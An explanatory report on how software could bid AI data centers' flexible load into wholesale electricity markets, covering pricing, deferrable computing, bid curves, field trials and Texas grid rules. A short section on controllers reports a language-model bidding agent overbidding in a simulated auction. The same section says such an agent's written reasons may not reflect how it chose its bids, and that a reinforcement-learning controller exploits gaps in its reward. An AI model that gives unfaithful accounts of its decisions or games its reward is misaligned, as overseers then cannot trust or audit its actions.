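# Autonomous AI bidding of flexible data center load in electricity markets

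## How is electricity bought and sold, and what makes data center load flexible?

A data center is a building full of servers, and its electricity use depends on the work those servers do. Some of that work can wait an hour or a day, run more slowly, or run in another building. Flexible load is electricity use that a consumer can reduce, delay or move at an acceptable cost. A data center's owner can use this flexibility to cut the power bill by computing when electricity is cheap. The owner can also sell it to the grid operator, which runs a regional electricity market and balances its grid. Wholesale prices change every few minutes, too often for a person to weigh each decision, so software tends to do the trading. A bidding agent is software that chooses and submits electricity bids without a person approving each one. Commercial versions, called autobidders, already trade on behalf of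 many grid batteries, but their use for data centers is newer.

### Power, energy and the size of the demand

Power is the rate of electricity use at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW). Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A data center that draws a steady 200 MW uses 200 MWh in an hour and 4,800 MWh in a day. National figures use gigawatts (1,000 MW) and terawatt-hours (a million MWh).

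Engineers have to build power lines and power stations for the highest draw, measured in megawatts, while customers are billed for the energy they use, measured in megawatt-hours. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8%, which is an average draw of about 74 gigawatts. Data centers use only about half of the grid capacity they request, because they build in spare equipment and room for maintenance. The forecast therefore implies 148 gigawatts of grid connections.

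Smith and colleagues' forecast for 2030 is wide, at 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity, and depends most on how heavily the servers that answer users' requests are used. Raising both their utilisation and their idle power from 20% to 30% adds a fifth to the total. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, counts announced and half-built sites, whereas the Berkeley Lab team counts chip shipments. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) still arrives at similar figures of 4% to 5% of US electricity today and 9% to 17% by 2030. The agreement about 2030 is weaker evidence than the agreement about today, because both forecasts depend on the industry carrying out its current plans.

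### How the market sets a price

Generators send the grid operator offers, each stating a quantity of electricity and a price. The operator then runs economic dispatch, a calculation that finds the cheapest feasible set of resources to meet demand. Suppose three generators make offers for an hour when demand is 1,550 MW, including 200 MW from a data center.

| Generator | Quantity offered | Offer price | Quantity used |
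| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 MW | $20 per MWh | 1,000 MW |
| B | 500 MW | $40 per MWh | 500 MW |
| C | 500 MW | $120 per MWh | 50 MW |

Dispatch takes the cheapest power first, so A and B run at full output and C supplies the last 50 MW. The next megawatt would also have to come from C, so the price is $120. All three generators receive that price and all buyers pay it. Buyers pay 1,550 × $120 = $186,000 for the hour, although the generators offered that power for a total of $46,000. The data center's share of the bill is $24,000.

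When every generator is paid the same clearing price, a price-taker (a participant that treats the market price as given) does best by offering at its true cost. If generators were paid their own offer prices instead, each would try to guess the highest accepted offer and bid just below it. A price-maker, which accounts for its own effect on the price, may not do best by offering at its true cost, even with a single clearing price. In the example, C's 50 MW is about 3% of demand but triples the price for everyone. If demand fell by slightly more than 50 MW, C would shut down and the price would drop to $40. The data center is large enough to cause that drop alone, which raises the question of market power, the ability to move the price profitably.

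The example ignores the limits of transmission lines. Suppose that the data center and generator C sit together at the end of a line that can carry only 100 MW, with everyone else on the other side. C then has to supply 100 MW of the data center's power. Demand on the far side, including the power sent down the line, is 1,450 MW, which A and B can cover, so the price there is $40. The data center still pays $120. These wholesale prices at each point on the grid are called locational prices, and they differ between points when lines are full.

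When no available generator can relieve an overloaded line, PJM, the grid operator for the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, prices the overload at an administrative penalty, by default $2,000 per MWh in the real-time market. *Market Monitor Report* (2026), by Monitoring Analytics, found that the contribution of these penalties to the average real-time price rose from $5.32 per MWh in the first half of 2025 to $14.75 in the first half of 2026, when the average price was $72.54. They caused more of the increase in the average price than fuel did. Monitoring Analytics, which monitors PJM's market, argues that PJM triggers most of the penalties wrongly, by entering line limits that are typically 5% below the rated ones. On May 26, 2026, lines in Data Center Alley, the cluster in northern Virginia, were over their limits for several hours. A bidding agent there would respond partly to the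 cost of power and partly to how PJM operates its dispatch software.

### Day-ahead and real-time markets

Grid operators run this calculation in two rounds. In the day-ahead market, participants submit bid curves for each hour of the next day. A bid curve lists how much a participant will buy or sell at each price. The results are financially binding. On the day itself, the grid operator repeats economic dispatch about every five minutes, and the real-time market settles only the differences from the day-ahead position.

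For example, a data center buys 200 MWh day-ahead at $60 per MWh, for a total of $12,000. During the hour of delivery, the real-time price is $120 per MWh and the data center uses only 140 MWh. It receives $7,200 for the 60 MWh it did not use, which reduces its net cost to $4,800. If it had used all 200 MWh, it would have paid the full $12,000.

Most energy is bought in the day-ahead market. In PJM, day-ahead purchases covered about 98% of the electricity that consumers used from January through July 2026, according to Monitoring Analytics. The real-time market is small by volume, but its price applies to any change from the day-ahead schedule, so it is the relevant price for a consumer that can cut or add load at a few minutes' notice. Many data centers pay neither price directly, because a utility or retailer buys electricity for them and charges a contract rate. Software can then respond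 to wholesale prices only if the contract passes them through.

### Capacity, reserves and demand response

Energy makes up about two thirds of the cost of wholesale power. From January through July 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost a total of $116.53 per MWh, 46% more than in the same months of 2025. Monitoring Analytics divides that total as follows.

| Component | Cost per MWh | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
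| Energy | $75.47 | 64.8% |
| Transmission | $19.38 | 16.6% |
| Capacity | $19.34 | 16.6% |
| Reserves and other ancillary services | $1.66 | 1.4% |
| Administration | $0.68 | 0.6% |

Capacity payments go to resources that promise to be available in a future year. PJM holds auctions to buy enough capacity for its forecast of peak demand plus a margin. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, has no capacity auction and relies on very high energy prices during shortages to attract investment. Reserves are resources that stand ready to respond within minutes if a power station fails. Resources that provide regulation follow a signal that changes every few seconds. Regulation is a small expense, but its cost in PJM rose from $149 million in the first seven months of 2025 to $514 million in the same months of 2026.

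Demand response is payment to consumers for using less electricity when the grid operator asks or the market price is high enough. A meter can't measure what a consumer would have used otherwise, so that quantity has to be estimated. The estimate is called the baseline, and the consumer is paid for the baseline minus its metered use. If a data center would have drawn 200 MW and draws 140 MW, it has reduced its load by 60 MW. But if the baseline is 220 MW, the grid operator pays for a reduction of 80 MW, which is 20 MW too much. A common method is to average the consumer's use in the same hours of recent similar days, perhaps with an adjustment for the hours just before the request. This works reasonably well for an office building, where use follows a steady pattern, but a data center's recent use depends on a schedule that its own software chose. A consumer that buys less at a high price,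 as in the day-ahead example above, needs no baseline, because the settlement compares its metered use with a quantity it had already bought.

PJM paid only $21 million for demand response in its energy market over those seven months, out of a total wholesale cost of $56.7 billion. Consumers can also sell reductions in their electricity use as capacity, and the capacity line includes those payments.

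Data centers' best-documented effect on other customers' bills comes through capacity costs. Monitoring Analytics calculates that data center load in the capacity auctions added $10.48 per MWh to the cost of wholesale power in PJM from January through July 2026, or 9.0% of the total. Without that load, power would have cost $106.05 per MWh. The 9.0% is the increase in what all customers paid, not the share of costs that data centers bore, and it excludes whatever data centers added to energy and transmission costs (Utility Dive, 2026). Across PJM's last four capacity auctions, data centers added $29.4 billion, nearly half of the $63.6 billion total reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026).

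PJM buys capacity against a forecast that includes data centers not yet built, so a planned data center can raise the price years before it opens, even if it never does. In November 2026, the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates urged PJM to delay its December auction until it took data centers out of the forecast, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*.

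### Who oversees the markets

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate wholesale electricity sales. It approves the market rules of most US grid operators and penalises violations. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission explains that FERC regulates PJM, the grid operator serving thirteen states and the District of Columbia. State commissions like Pennsylvania's oversee local utilities. In Texas, the Public Utility Commission of Texas oversees the ERCOT market because the ERCOT grid lies within one state and has few links to its neighbours. FERC still has authority there over reliability standards and some authority over market manipulation.

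Each of these markets also has a market monitor, an independent body that watches the market and refers suspected violations to regulators. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) lists the firm's tasks, including watching for market power and manipulation, looking for flaws in the rules and recommending changes. A monitor can publish its findings, but it does not impose fines. Those findings concern how market participants behave more than how much customers pay. For example, in *MARKET MONITOR FINDS PJM WHOLESALE ELECTRICITY MARKETS COMPETITIVE* (2026), Monitoring Analytics judged the results of PJM's energy market competitive for the first nine months of 2026, a period that included much of the price rise described above.

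### Which computing can wait

Training, the process of fitting an AI model to data, can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, so an operator can stop the run and resume it later, losing only the work since the last save. Batch jobs, such as preparing data or processing a backlog of documents overnight, have a deadline, but no one needs the results immediately. Most inference, the use of a finished model, can't wait, because a person who has asked a chatbot a question expects the answer in seconds. Its power use therefore rises and falls with the number of users. Some inference is batch work and can be delayed. Dhakal, Chamana and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities*, report that training holds a high and fairly steady load, apart from brief disturbances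 when chips communicate or save checkpoints, while inference load comes in bursts. They warn that the pattern varies with the model, the hardware and the scheduling.

An operator has three ways to flex this work. The simplest is to stop a job and run it later, when power is cheaper. How much work the operator can postpone depends on how fast the site can catch up. *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, 2025) takes 80% as a typical utilisation rate, which leaves 20% of capacity for postponed work. Suppose the 200 MW data center in the example could draw at most 250 MW. If it cuts 60 MW for five hours, it postpones 300 MWh of computing. With 50 MW of headroom, it then needs six hours at full power to clear the backlog. Another cut during that time would add to the backlog.

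The operator can also slow the work down by capping the power that each chip may draw. The job continues, and the operator can adjust the cap within seconds. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server still draws 20% of its rated power, so even stopping all work saves less than the full load unless someone switches the machines off. The power used for cooling falls only gradually because the building holds heat, so a fast reduction has to come almost entirely from the servers.

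The operator can also move the work to a data center where power is cheaper. This requires spare chips and a copy of the data at the other site, and it suits a company with many locations. Moving the work lowers demand at one point on the grid and raises it at another, so the gain depends on the difference between the locational prices at those two points.

Estimates of what this flexibility is worth to the grid come mainly from models. Knittel and colleagues simulated the power systems of Texas, the Mid-Atlantic and the western US in 2030, letting data centers shift up to a fifth of their demand by between 1 and 24 hours. Total system costs fell in every case, by up to 5% in Texas. Carbon emissions fell by as much as 40% in Texas but rose by up to 3% in the other two regions, where steadier demand let coal plants run more evenly. The simulation schedules the shifts to minimise the cost of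 the whole system. A data center's bidding agent would minimise the data center's own cost, which would lead to the same shifts only if prices gave it the right incentives and it could not profit by influencing them. The one-fifth figure is also an assumption drawn from utilisation rates, not a measure of how much work customers would let an operator postpone.

Dhakal and colleagues divide flexibility into three types according to what the grid receives. Deferrable energy comes from moving computing over hours or days, which suits the energy markets. Fast modulation changes power over seconds or minutes without necessarily lowering the total, as regulation service requires. Interruptible service is a commitment to cut load under stated conditions. It needs terms for the baseline, the notice, the recovery and the penalty for failing to perform. The same data center might offer all three, depending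 on its grid operator's participation categories.

### Batteries and backup generators

A data center can also draw less power from the grid without slowing its computing. Most have batteries to power the servers during brief outages, and diesel or gas generators for longer ones. If the 200 MW site supplies 60 MW from its own equipment, its grid draw falls to 140 MW, the same as if it had paused 60 MW of training.

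A battery runs for minutes or hours and then has to recharge, which adds load later. A generator adds no later load, but it burns fuel, and air-quality permits usually restrict its hours. Either may be unavailable because the operator is holding it for an outage. Dhakal and colleagues found simulations and demonstrations in which backup batteries supported the grid, but they treat these as proof of technical potential, not of what a typical site could offer. Skinner (2026) writes in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* that in an emergency, grid operators can seek authority from the Department of Energy to direct large customers onto backup generation as a last resort.

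A grid operator cannot tell from the meter alone whether a drop in a data center's load came from a paused training run, a discharging battery or a running generator. It needs data from inside the site to know the source, how long the reduction can last and how much load will come back afterwards.

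## How does an AI system turn computing jobs into electricity bids?

A bidding agent converts a data center's job queue, which lists work, priorities and deadlines, into bids to the grid operator for quantities of electricity at stated prices. After the market clears, the agent converts the result into instructions for processors. Most of the difficulty is in putting a price on delaying a job.

### The control loop

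The agent first forecasts prices and job arrivals. Predicting every job a day ahead is impractical at a large site, but predicting totals is easier. *Should Small-Scale Data Centers Participate in the Day-Ahead Electricity Market?* (Figini and Paolone, 2026) presents a bidding model for data centers under 20 MW. The model forecasts urgent work for each period of the day, because that work has to run on arrival, and flexible work only as a daily total. It considers many scenarios, each a possible day of prices, jobs and weather, so the bid doesn't depend on a single forecast.

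Next, the agent estimates what each job loses by waiting. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes four tiers of jobs used by Emerald AI, which makes software for controlling data centers' power use. Flex 0 jobs can't slow down. Flex 1, 2 and 3 jobs can lose up to 10%, 25% and 50% of their average speed over three to six hours. A simulator predicts how fast each job would run at a given power. The tiers limit delay but don't give it a dollar cost, which a bidding agent would need. Customers would also need a reason to label their jobs honestly, such as a discount for flexibility, because otherwise they can choose Flex 0 for everything.

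The agent uses these estimates to build a bid curve and submits it to the grid operator. The operator runs economic dispatch and returns a quantity, which becomes the site's power target.

The software can meet that target by capping the power of each chip, pausing jobs, or giving a job fewer processors. Colangelo and colleagues found that capping has almost no overhead. The other two methods require a training job to save a checkpoint first. The software also has to choose which jobs to slow. Emerald's "greedy" policy slows the most flexible jobs first so that it affects as few as possible, and its "fair" policy spreads the slowdown across all jobs in proportion to their tiers.

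Finally, the data center has to catch up on postponed work, so the agent has to include the electricity for that work in its next round of bids. If many sites catch up at once, they could create a new peak in demand.

Planning and power control can run at different intervals. *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (Liu, Figini and Paolone, 2026) describes a system in which an upper layer plans trades and jobs every 15 minutes and a lower layer corrects the site's power every minute. In simulations, the lower layer substantially reduced deviations from the plan and the charges for them. The simulated site's battery did much of the correcting, so the result is weaker evidence for sites that can only adjust their computing.

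### The optimisation problem

The agent looks for the schedule with the lowest total cost. In a simple form, it has to

minimise Σₜ (πₜLₜ − Mₜ) + Σⱼ cⱼDⱼ

Here πₜ is the electricity price in hour t, Lₜ is the energy that the site uses, and Mₜ is the revenue from selling reserves or demand response. For each job j, Dⱼ is the delay in hours and cⱼ is the cost per hour of delay. The agent minimises energy cost plus delay cost minus market revenue. The energy cost already reflects savings from using less electricity when prices are high, so including them in Mₜ would count them twice.

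The schedule has to satisfy two main constraints. If xⱼₜ is the energy that job j receives in hour t, and Eⱼ is the energy it needs in total, then

Σₜ xⱼₜ = Eⱼ, summed over the hours before job j's deadline

Lₜ = Uₜ + Σⱼ xⱼₜ ≤ K, in every hour

The first line requires each job to finish on time. In the second, Uₜ is the urgent load, which the agent can't move, and K is the most energy the site can draw in an hour.

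Prices and jobs are uncertain, so Figini and Paolone minimise a weighted mix of the average cost across all scenarios and the average cost in the worst ones. An operator worried about very expensive days gives more weight to the worst scenarios. The model also penalises departures from the day-ahead schedule and allows a small share of the work to miss its target. It sets a ceiling on computing for each period, and the data center's ordinary job scheduler schedules individual jobs within that ceiling.

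In a case study with data from a university data center in Switzerland, this strategy cut costs by 22% compared with a conventional time-of-use contract. The model also schedules a battery and solar panels and sells waste heat, so postponed computing accounts for only part of the saving.

Selling regulation requires a different bid. The data center offers an average power A and a reserve R. Every few seconds, the grid operator sends a signal y between −1 and 1, and the site has to draw A + yR. With an average of 150 MW and a reserve of 40 MW, a signal of −0.5 means a target of 130 MW. A larger reserve earns more, but it forces larger swings in power and delays more jobs.

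*Investigating Power Consumption Flexibility of AI Data Centers for Demand Response Participation* (Acun, Hankendi and colleagues, 2026) searched for the best values of A and R for simulated data centers with 1,000 servers. The best reserves were between 18% and 55% of average power, and energy costs fell by 17% to 54%. Training offered more flexibility than inference. In emergency demand response, where the site only has to cut its load, the reductions reached 20%.

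These results assume that customers will accept long delays. Acun and colleagues let jobs take four to six times as long as they would on an uncapped, empty system, including time in the queue, and up to a tenth of jobs could exceed that limit. Emerald's most flexible tier lets a job take about twice as long as normal, so a data center with Emerald's limits would have less flexibility to sell.

### What price should the data center bid?

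A data center should pay no more for a megawatt-hour than the value of the computing it powers. The H100, an NVIDIA processor common in AI data centers, can draw about 700 watts. *Green500* (2026), a paper on measuring a computing cluster's efficiency, describes tests of the H100 at power caps of 350, 500 and 700 watts. Suppose the rest of the server and the cooling double the 700 watts to 1.4 kW, and a customer rents the processor for $2 an hour. One megawatt-hour then runs it for 1,000 ÷ 1.4 = 714 hours, for about $1,430 in rent.

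That is about 20 times PJM's average real-time price of $72.54 in the first half of 2026. At the average price, electricity costs about 10 cents of each $2 hour. If an idle server still draws a fifth of its power, as Smith and colleagues assume, stopping saves only 1.12 kW and pays only when the price exceeds about $1,790.

The $2 rent is an assumption, and each extra dollar of rent raises the threshold by $714. The conclusion holds across a wide range of rents, since at a high but unexceptional price of $120 per MWh, stopping pays only if the computing is worth less than 17 cents per processor-hour.

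All of this applies to computing that the data center loses for good. A postponed job still earns its rent, provided that the site has idle processors to run it later. The data center then loses only the price of electricity at the later time and the cost of the delay, so

bid price = expected later price + cost of delay per MWh

Suppose the 200 MW site from the previous section expects to pay $40 per MWh overnight. Part of its load is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. If delaying this work costs 5 cents per processor-hour, or 0.05 ÷ 1.4 × 1,000 = $36 per MWh, the bid price is $40 + $36 = $76 per MWh. Document processing is less urgent, with a delay cost of 3 cents per processor-hour, so its bid price is $61 per MWh. The site's bid curve is as follows.

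| Work | Power | Highest price worth paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live inference and urgent training | 140 MW | $1,430 per MWh |
| Fine-tuning | 40 MW | $76 per MWh |
| Document processing | 20 MW | $61 per MWh |

At $60 the site buys all 200 MW. At $70 it postpones the document processing and buys 180 MW, and at $120 it buys 140 MW. Nearly all of the useful bidding concerns the bottom two rows of the table.

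These bid prices change during the day. As a deadline approaches, fewer cheap hours remain, so the expected price of running the job later rises, and the bid price rises with it. Once a job must run immediately or finish late, its bid price jumps to reflect the full penalty for lateness. A backlog also raises bid prices, because it leaves fewer idle processors to run postponed jobs.

Slowing a job can cost less than stopping it. Suppose a power cap cuts power use by 25% and speed by 10%. The data center loses 20 cents of rent per hour and saves 0.35 kW, a cost of $571 per MWh saved. Colangelo and colleagues found that light caps slowed AI jobs modestly, while deeper caps slowed them much more.

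Acun and colleagues found that deep power caps on older P100 processors can slow jobs so much that they use more energy in total. Cutting power by 73% made one language-model training job take four times as long and use about 7% more energy. Cutting power by 71% made an inference job take ten times as long and use nearly three times the energy. A bidding agent that assumed speed falls in proportion to power would price some of these reductions too low.

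### Four kinds of controller

The simplest controller follows fixed rules, such as "pause fine-tuning above $76 per MWh and resume below $60". Its designers choose the thresholds in advance, and it doesn't calculate an optimum. Anyone who reads the rules and knows the price can predict what the controller will do. But fixed thresholds ignore deadlines and backlogs, so the controller may pause a job that will then miss its deadline.

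An optimiser solves a problem like the one above, usually from scratch for each bidding round. Figini and Paolone's model and Acun and colleagues' model both work this way, but with different search methods. An auditor can read the objective, run the program again with the same inputs, and change one input to see how the bid changes. The inputs are harder to check. If the data center enters a delay cost of 10 cents instead of 5, the bid price for fine-tuning rises from $76 to $111, and an outsider would need evidence from customer contracts to know which figure was right.

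Machine learning can speed up an optimiser without replacing it. Testing many possible bids in a detailed simulator can take hours, which is too slow for a market that requires new bids every hour. *Learning a Data Center Model for Efficient Demand Response* (Clark, Acun and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network on about 81,000 simulated cases to predict the simulator's costs. A program then adjusts the bid step by step to lower the predicted cost, and finds bids of similar quality about 15,000 times faster. The network is opaque, but an auditor can run the chosen bid through the original simulator and compare the costs.

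A reinforcement learning controller learns its bidding policy through trial and error. It tries actions in a simulated or real market, receives a numerical reward, such as profit minus penalties for late jobs, and shifts towards actions that earned higher rewards. It optimises the reward as written, so it ignores anything the designers left out. An auditor cannot read the reason for a bid from the controller's learned weights, but can check the reward formula and test the controller in many situations. Those tests may miss a situation in which it behaves badly.

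A language-model agent receives its goal in ordinary words, along with market data, and writes a bid. How well it optimises depends heavily on how its instructions are worded. *Behavioral Generative Agents for Power Dispatch and Auction* (Li, Kim and Chen, 2026) simulated an auction in which two technology firms bid for the right to draw power at two sites. The study gave one model, gpt-oss-120b, three sets of instructions and ran each version 30 times. With only the auction rules and its own valuations, the agent bid too much and sometimes kept raising its bid after its rival had withdrawn. When told to compare value and cost and maximise profit in the next round, it bid almost exactly as a standard formula would. When told to consider the final outcome, it bid more aggressively early on than in the second version, but less aggressively than in the first.

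The agents' short written journals helped Li and colleagues trace the overbidding to a misplaced aim of "securing" the site. The journals are easier to read than a neural network's weights, but they are weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with the number it chose.

Li and colleagues also had a language model run a simulated home battery while playing three different personalities. With two of them, the model kept more charge in reserve after reading a few examples of how another model had responded to a blackout, even though charge left at the end earned nothing. Because the examples changed its behavior without any change to its code or weights, an auditor would need the full instructions and history behind every bid. Both experiments were small, and neither involved hourly bids for a working data center.

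### What the field trials tested

The most detailed public test of flexible AI computing took place in Phoenix in May 2025. Emerald AI ran its control software, Conductor, on 256 NVIDIA A100 processors in an Oracle data center, and two local utilities helped set the requirements. On two days of high demand, the cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours, took 15 minutes over each change, and stayed below its earlier level afterwards, as required. Colangelo and colleagues report that all 212 jobs across 33 experiments stayed within their agreed limits. *Nature Energy* later published the results, according to Latitude Media's *Emerald AI integrates with NVIDIA DSX Flex*.

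The test shows that software can hold a power target for hours without a battery, though not that every AI data center could do so. The team chose the mix of jobs and measured beforehand how each job responded to power limits. Depending on the mix, between 56% and 100% of the servers ran jobs that could slow by at least 10%. The team also measured only the processors' power, so the result excludes cooling and the rest of the building.

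A December 2025 trial in London removed some of these advantages. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) covers five days of tests on 96 newer NVIDIA processors drawing 130 kW. Jobs started at random, and Conductor did not know about them in advance. EPRI and National Grid, which runs the transmission network in England and Wales, sent 22 requests, some without warning.

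| | Phoenix | London |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processors | 256 | 96 |
| Jobs | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Fine-tuning and similar training |
| Largest cut | 25% | 40% |
| Longest cut | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Fastest response | 15-minute ramp in the utility tests | 30% within 40 seconds |

Conductor met all 200-plus power targets in the London trial, and during the long cuts the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance. But the trial included no live inference, which is the hardest work to slow. The 200 MW site in the earlier examples would also draw about 1,500 times as much power as the trial cluster.

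NVIDIA says it and Emerald AI also ran trials in Chicago, Virginia and Portland. *Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026) reports that they had completed six demonstrations by September 2026. Sivaram is Emerald's chief executive, and Emerald helped lead the reporting of both the Phoenix and London results.

Google's programme is much larger, but Google has published less detail about it. According to *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids*, Google began by delaying non-urgent work such as video processing when the grid was short of power. It then reduced machine-learning work during three grid events in Omaha, and in 2025 it signed its first two contracts covering such work, with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority. *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Google had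 added Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy, and that its contracts included 1 gigawatt of demand response. That is the amount Google has agreed to make available, not a measured reduction. Terrell, who heads Google's advanced energy work, adds that only certain sites can offer demand response.

As recently as 2024, a US Department of Energy report found no US data centers other than Google's that adjusted their operation to the grid's needs, according to Canary Media's *Google’s new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*.

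### How much of this is autonomous today?

Software can already control a cluster's power without a person approving each step. In London, Conductor received a target and decided by itself which jobs to slow or pause. But people at National Grid and EPRI decided when to send a request and how large to make it, and the software didn't bid. Google's gigawatt of flexible load comes from contracts that its staff negotiated with utilities. Colangelo and colleagues leave participation in wholesale markets to future work. Figini and Paolone, Acun and colleagues, and Li and colleagues tested their bidding systems only in simulations. Autonomous bidding of AI computing is therefore still mostly research, whereas autobidders already trade for many grid batteries.

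Part of the reason is that a faster grid connection is worth far more to a data center than a lower power bill. At $1,430 per MWh, one megawatt of processors in constant use earns about $12.5 million in rent a year. Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that the US grid could take up to 100 gigawatts of new data centers if they cut their power by about a quarter for up to 200 hours a year. Each megawatt would give up 50 MWh, worth at most about $72,000 even if the data center never makes up the lost work. If promising these cuts gets the data center connected a year earlier, the extra rent would be many times that loss, before subtracting the cost of the chips. A utility can write such a promise into a contract without a bidding agent.

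Some of these contracts already rely on software. Silicon Valley Power, the city utility of Santa Clara, California, offers data centers more capacity if they are flexible, and Emerald manages that flexibility (World Economic Forum, 2026). *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reports that utilities and data centers elsewhere were still looking for common operating guidelines in June 2026. NVIDIA, Emerald and the data center company Digital Realty planned to open a 96 MW site in Virginia by the end of 2026, more than 700 times the size of the London cluster. Its software is also designed to follow signals from the grid.

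## What do grid operators allow and require of a flexible data center?

The terms of a data center's grid connection determine how much a bidding agent can decide. The data center can submit a bid curve and let the grid operator set its load through economic dispatch. It can adjust its load in response to the market price without telling the operator. Or it can run normally until the operator orders a cut in an emergency.

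The 200 MW site from the earlier examples would postpone 20 MW of document processing at prices above $61 per MWh and 40 MW of fine-tuning above $76. If the operator dispatches the site, it uses those figures in calculating the market price. If the site decides alone, its agent can apply the same thresholds, but the operator learns of the drop only after the load has fallen. In an emergency, the site has to cut load whatever the price.

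### Dispatched load in Texas

A Controllable Load Resource is a consumer in ERCOT whose electricity use the grid operator raises or lowers through economic dispatch. According to *ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026), a set of slides by an ERCOT manager, the consumer has to qualify for dispatch, send ERCOT live measurements of its load, and work through a Qualified Scheduling Entity, a company that submits bids and receives instructions on its behalf. In return, the consumer can sell regulation and reserves and bid for energy in the day-ahead and real-time markets.

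ERCOT's *Related to PGRR145, Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026) gives the detailed rules. About every five minutes, ERCOT subtracts the controllable loads' metered use from the demand it must meet regardless of price. It then uses those loads' bid curves to decide how much of their demand to serve. If the price is $70, ERCOT instructs the 200 MW site to draw 180 MW.

ERCOT currently spreads each of these bids across a whole load zone, a large area containing many points on the grid, so the load is poorly suited to relieving one crowded line. In the earlier example, where the data center and an expensive generator sat together behind a full line, a cut at the data center would have saved $120 power, but a cut spread across the zone would mostly have saved $40 power. A rule change called NPRR1188 fixes this by treating each bid as one for energy at the site's own point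 on the grid. Groups of small sites that bid together keep the zone-wide treatment.

NPRR1188 also limits when a controllable load may report itself unavailable for dispatch. Under the older rule, a load that can't follow instructions may report this status and keep drawing power. Under the new rule, it may do so only when it is drawing no power. If it is still drawing power but can't follow instructions, it must report that instead. ERCOT's June 2026 text still lists these provisions as waiting for changes to ERCOT's systems.

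### A registration that the data center cannot drop at will

On June 18, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a stricter category, the Provisional Controllable Load Resource, to address a shortage of grid connections. Butler counts requests to connect about 438 gigawatts of large loads to ERCOT in May 2026, roughly 89% of them data centers. ERCOT's record peak demand is 85.5 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built. Rhodes and Weber (2026) calculate in *The Texas Flex* that powering a similar total by 2033 would take every power plant built in the country, even if construction ran at about twice its recent pace.

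ERCOT already lets generators connect before the surrounding lines can carry their full output, then limits their output through dispatch when those lines are full. Rhodes and Weber call this "connect and manage" and describe the provisional category as one of several attempts to extend it to loads. They leave open whether it will work as well for loads as it does for generators.

ERCOT will study a first batch of large loads together in an exercise called Batch Zero. For each provisional load, the study caps its Low Power Consumption, the level below which dispatch can't reduce it. This is in effect the firm part of the connection. If the study sets the cap at 140 MW for the 200 MW site, the site may draw the other 60 MW only when dispatch allows it, and ERCOT doesn't guarantee that it ever will. When a nearby line is close to overload, ERCOT can also lower the site's bid in the dispatch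 calculation, so a high bid alone can't keep the load running.

The registration lasts until an end date that ERCOT sets from the study. An owner who wants to leave earlier has to give 120 days' notice, and the site then drops to 140 MW until ERCOT completes new studies. A buyer of the site inherits these obligations. Provisional loads also can't sell regulation or reserves, which rules out the strategy that Acun and colleagues tested in simulation.

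ERCOT limits how fast a provisional load can change its consumption. Each minute, the load must ramp down by 10% to 20% of the gap between its lowest and highest permitted consumption, and it can ramp up by at most 20% of that gap. For the 200 MW site, the gap is 60 MW, so it must ramp down at 6 to 12 MW per minute and takes five to ten minutes to shed all 60 MW. In the field trials, the London cluster's fastest cut, scaled up to 200 MW, would be 90 MW per minute, which is above this range, while the 15-minute ramp in Phoenix would be a little over 3 MW per minute, which is below it. Software that can make the London cut can presumably be set to ramp more slowly, but an owner couldn't simply reuse the settings from either trial.

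The compliance test is fairly loose. Each month ERCOT calculates the percentage of minutes in which the site's reported ramp rates met the limits, excluding minutes when ERCOT ordered a faster or slower change. A result below 90% triggers a review. In a 30-day month with no excluded minutes, a site could miss the limits for 72 hours without triggering a review.

Repeated failures are much more expensive. ERCOT can revoke the registration for several ramp violations or for failing to follow dispatch, and the site then drops to 140 MW again. At the earlier figure of $12.5 million in yearly rent per megawatt, losing 60 MW would cost up to $750 million a year. That is far more than any plausible saving on the power bill, so the owner has a strong reason to keep the bidding agent well inside the rules.

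### Emergency cuts in Texas

Some ERCOT programmes curtail a load only when the grid is short of reserves. ERCOT triggers them based on a running total of the capacity that could respond immediately if a large power station failed. According to Butler, a Voluntary Early Curtailment Load must reduce its consumption when this total falls below 3,100 MW and ERCOT can't restore it within 30 minutes. The load then has 30 minutes to make the reduction. As of June 2026, ERCOT had not yet built this category into its systems.

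Emergency Response Service comes next, at 3,000 MW. ERCOT contracts for it by season, and the consumer promises to respond within either 10 or 30 minutes. A data center can sell this service without registering as a dispatchable load, but it needs a scheduling entity to make the offer.

Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, makes some load cuts compulsory. To carry them out, ERCOT is building a system to send curtailment instructions to particular groups of large loads when ERCOT expects tight grid conditions. The first version covers large loads that share a site with a generator and have a net-metering arrangement, in which the meter records the difference between the load and the generator's output. Later versions would add loads with at least 50% backup generation. ERCOT would notify these loads and have them curtail before it blacked out other customers. Butler gives example trigger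 points and look-ahead times, but ERCOT had not settled either.

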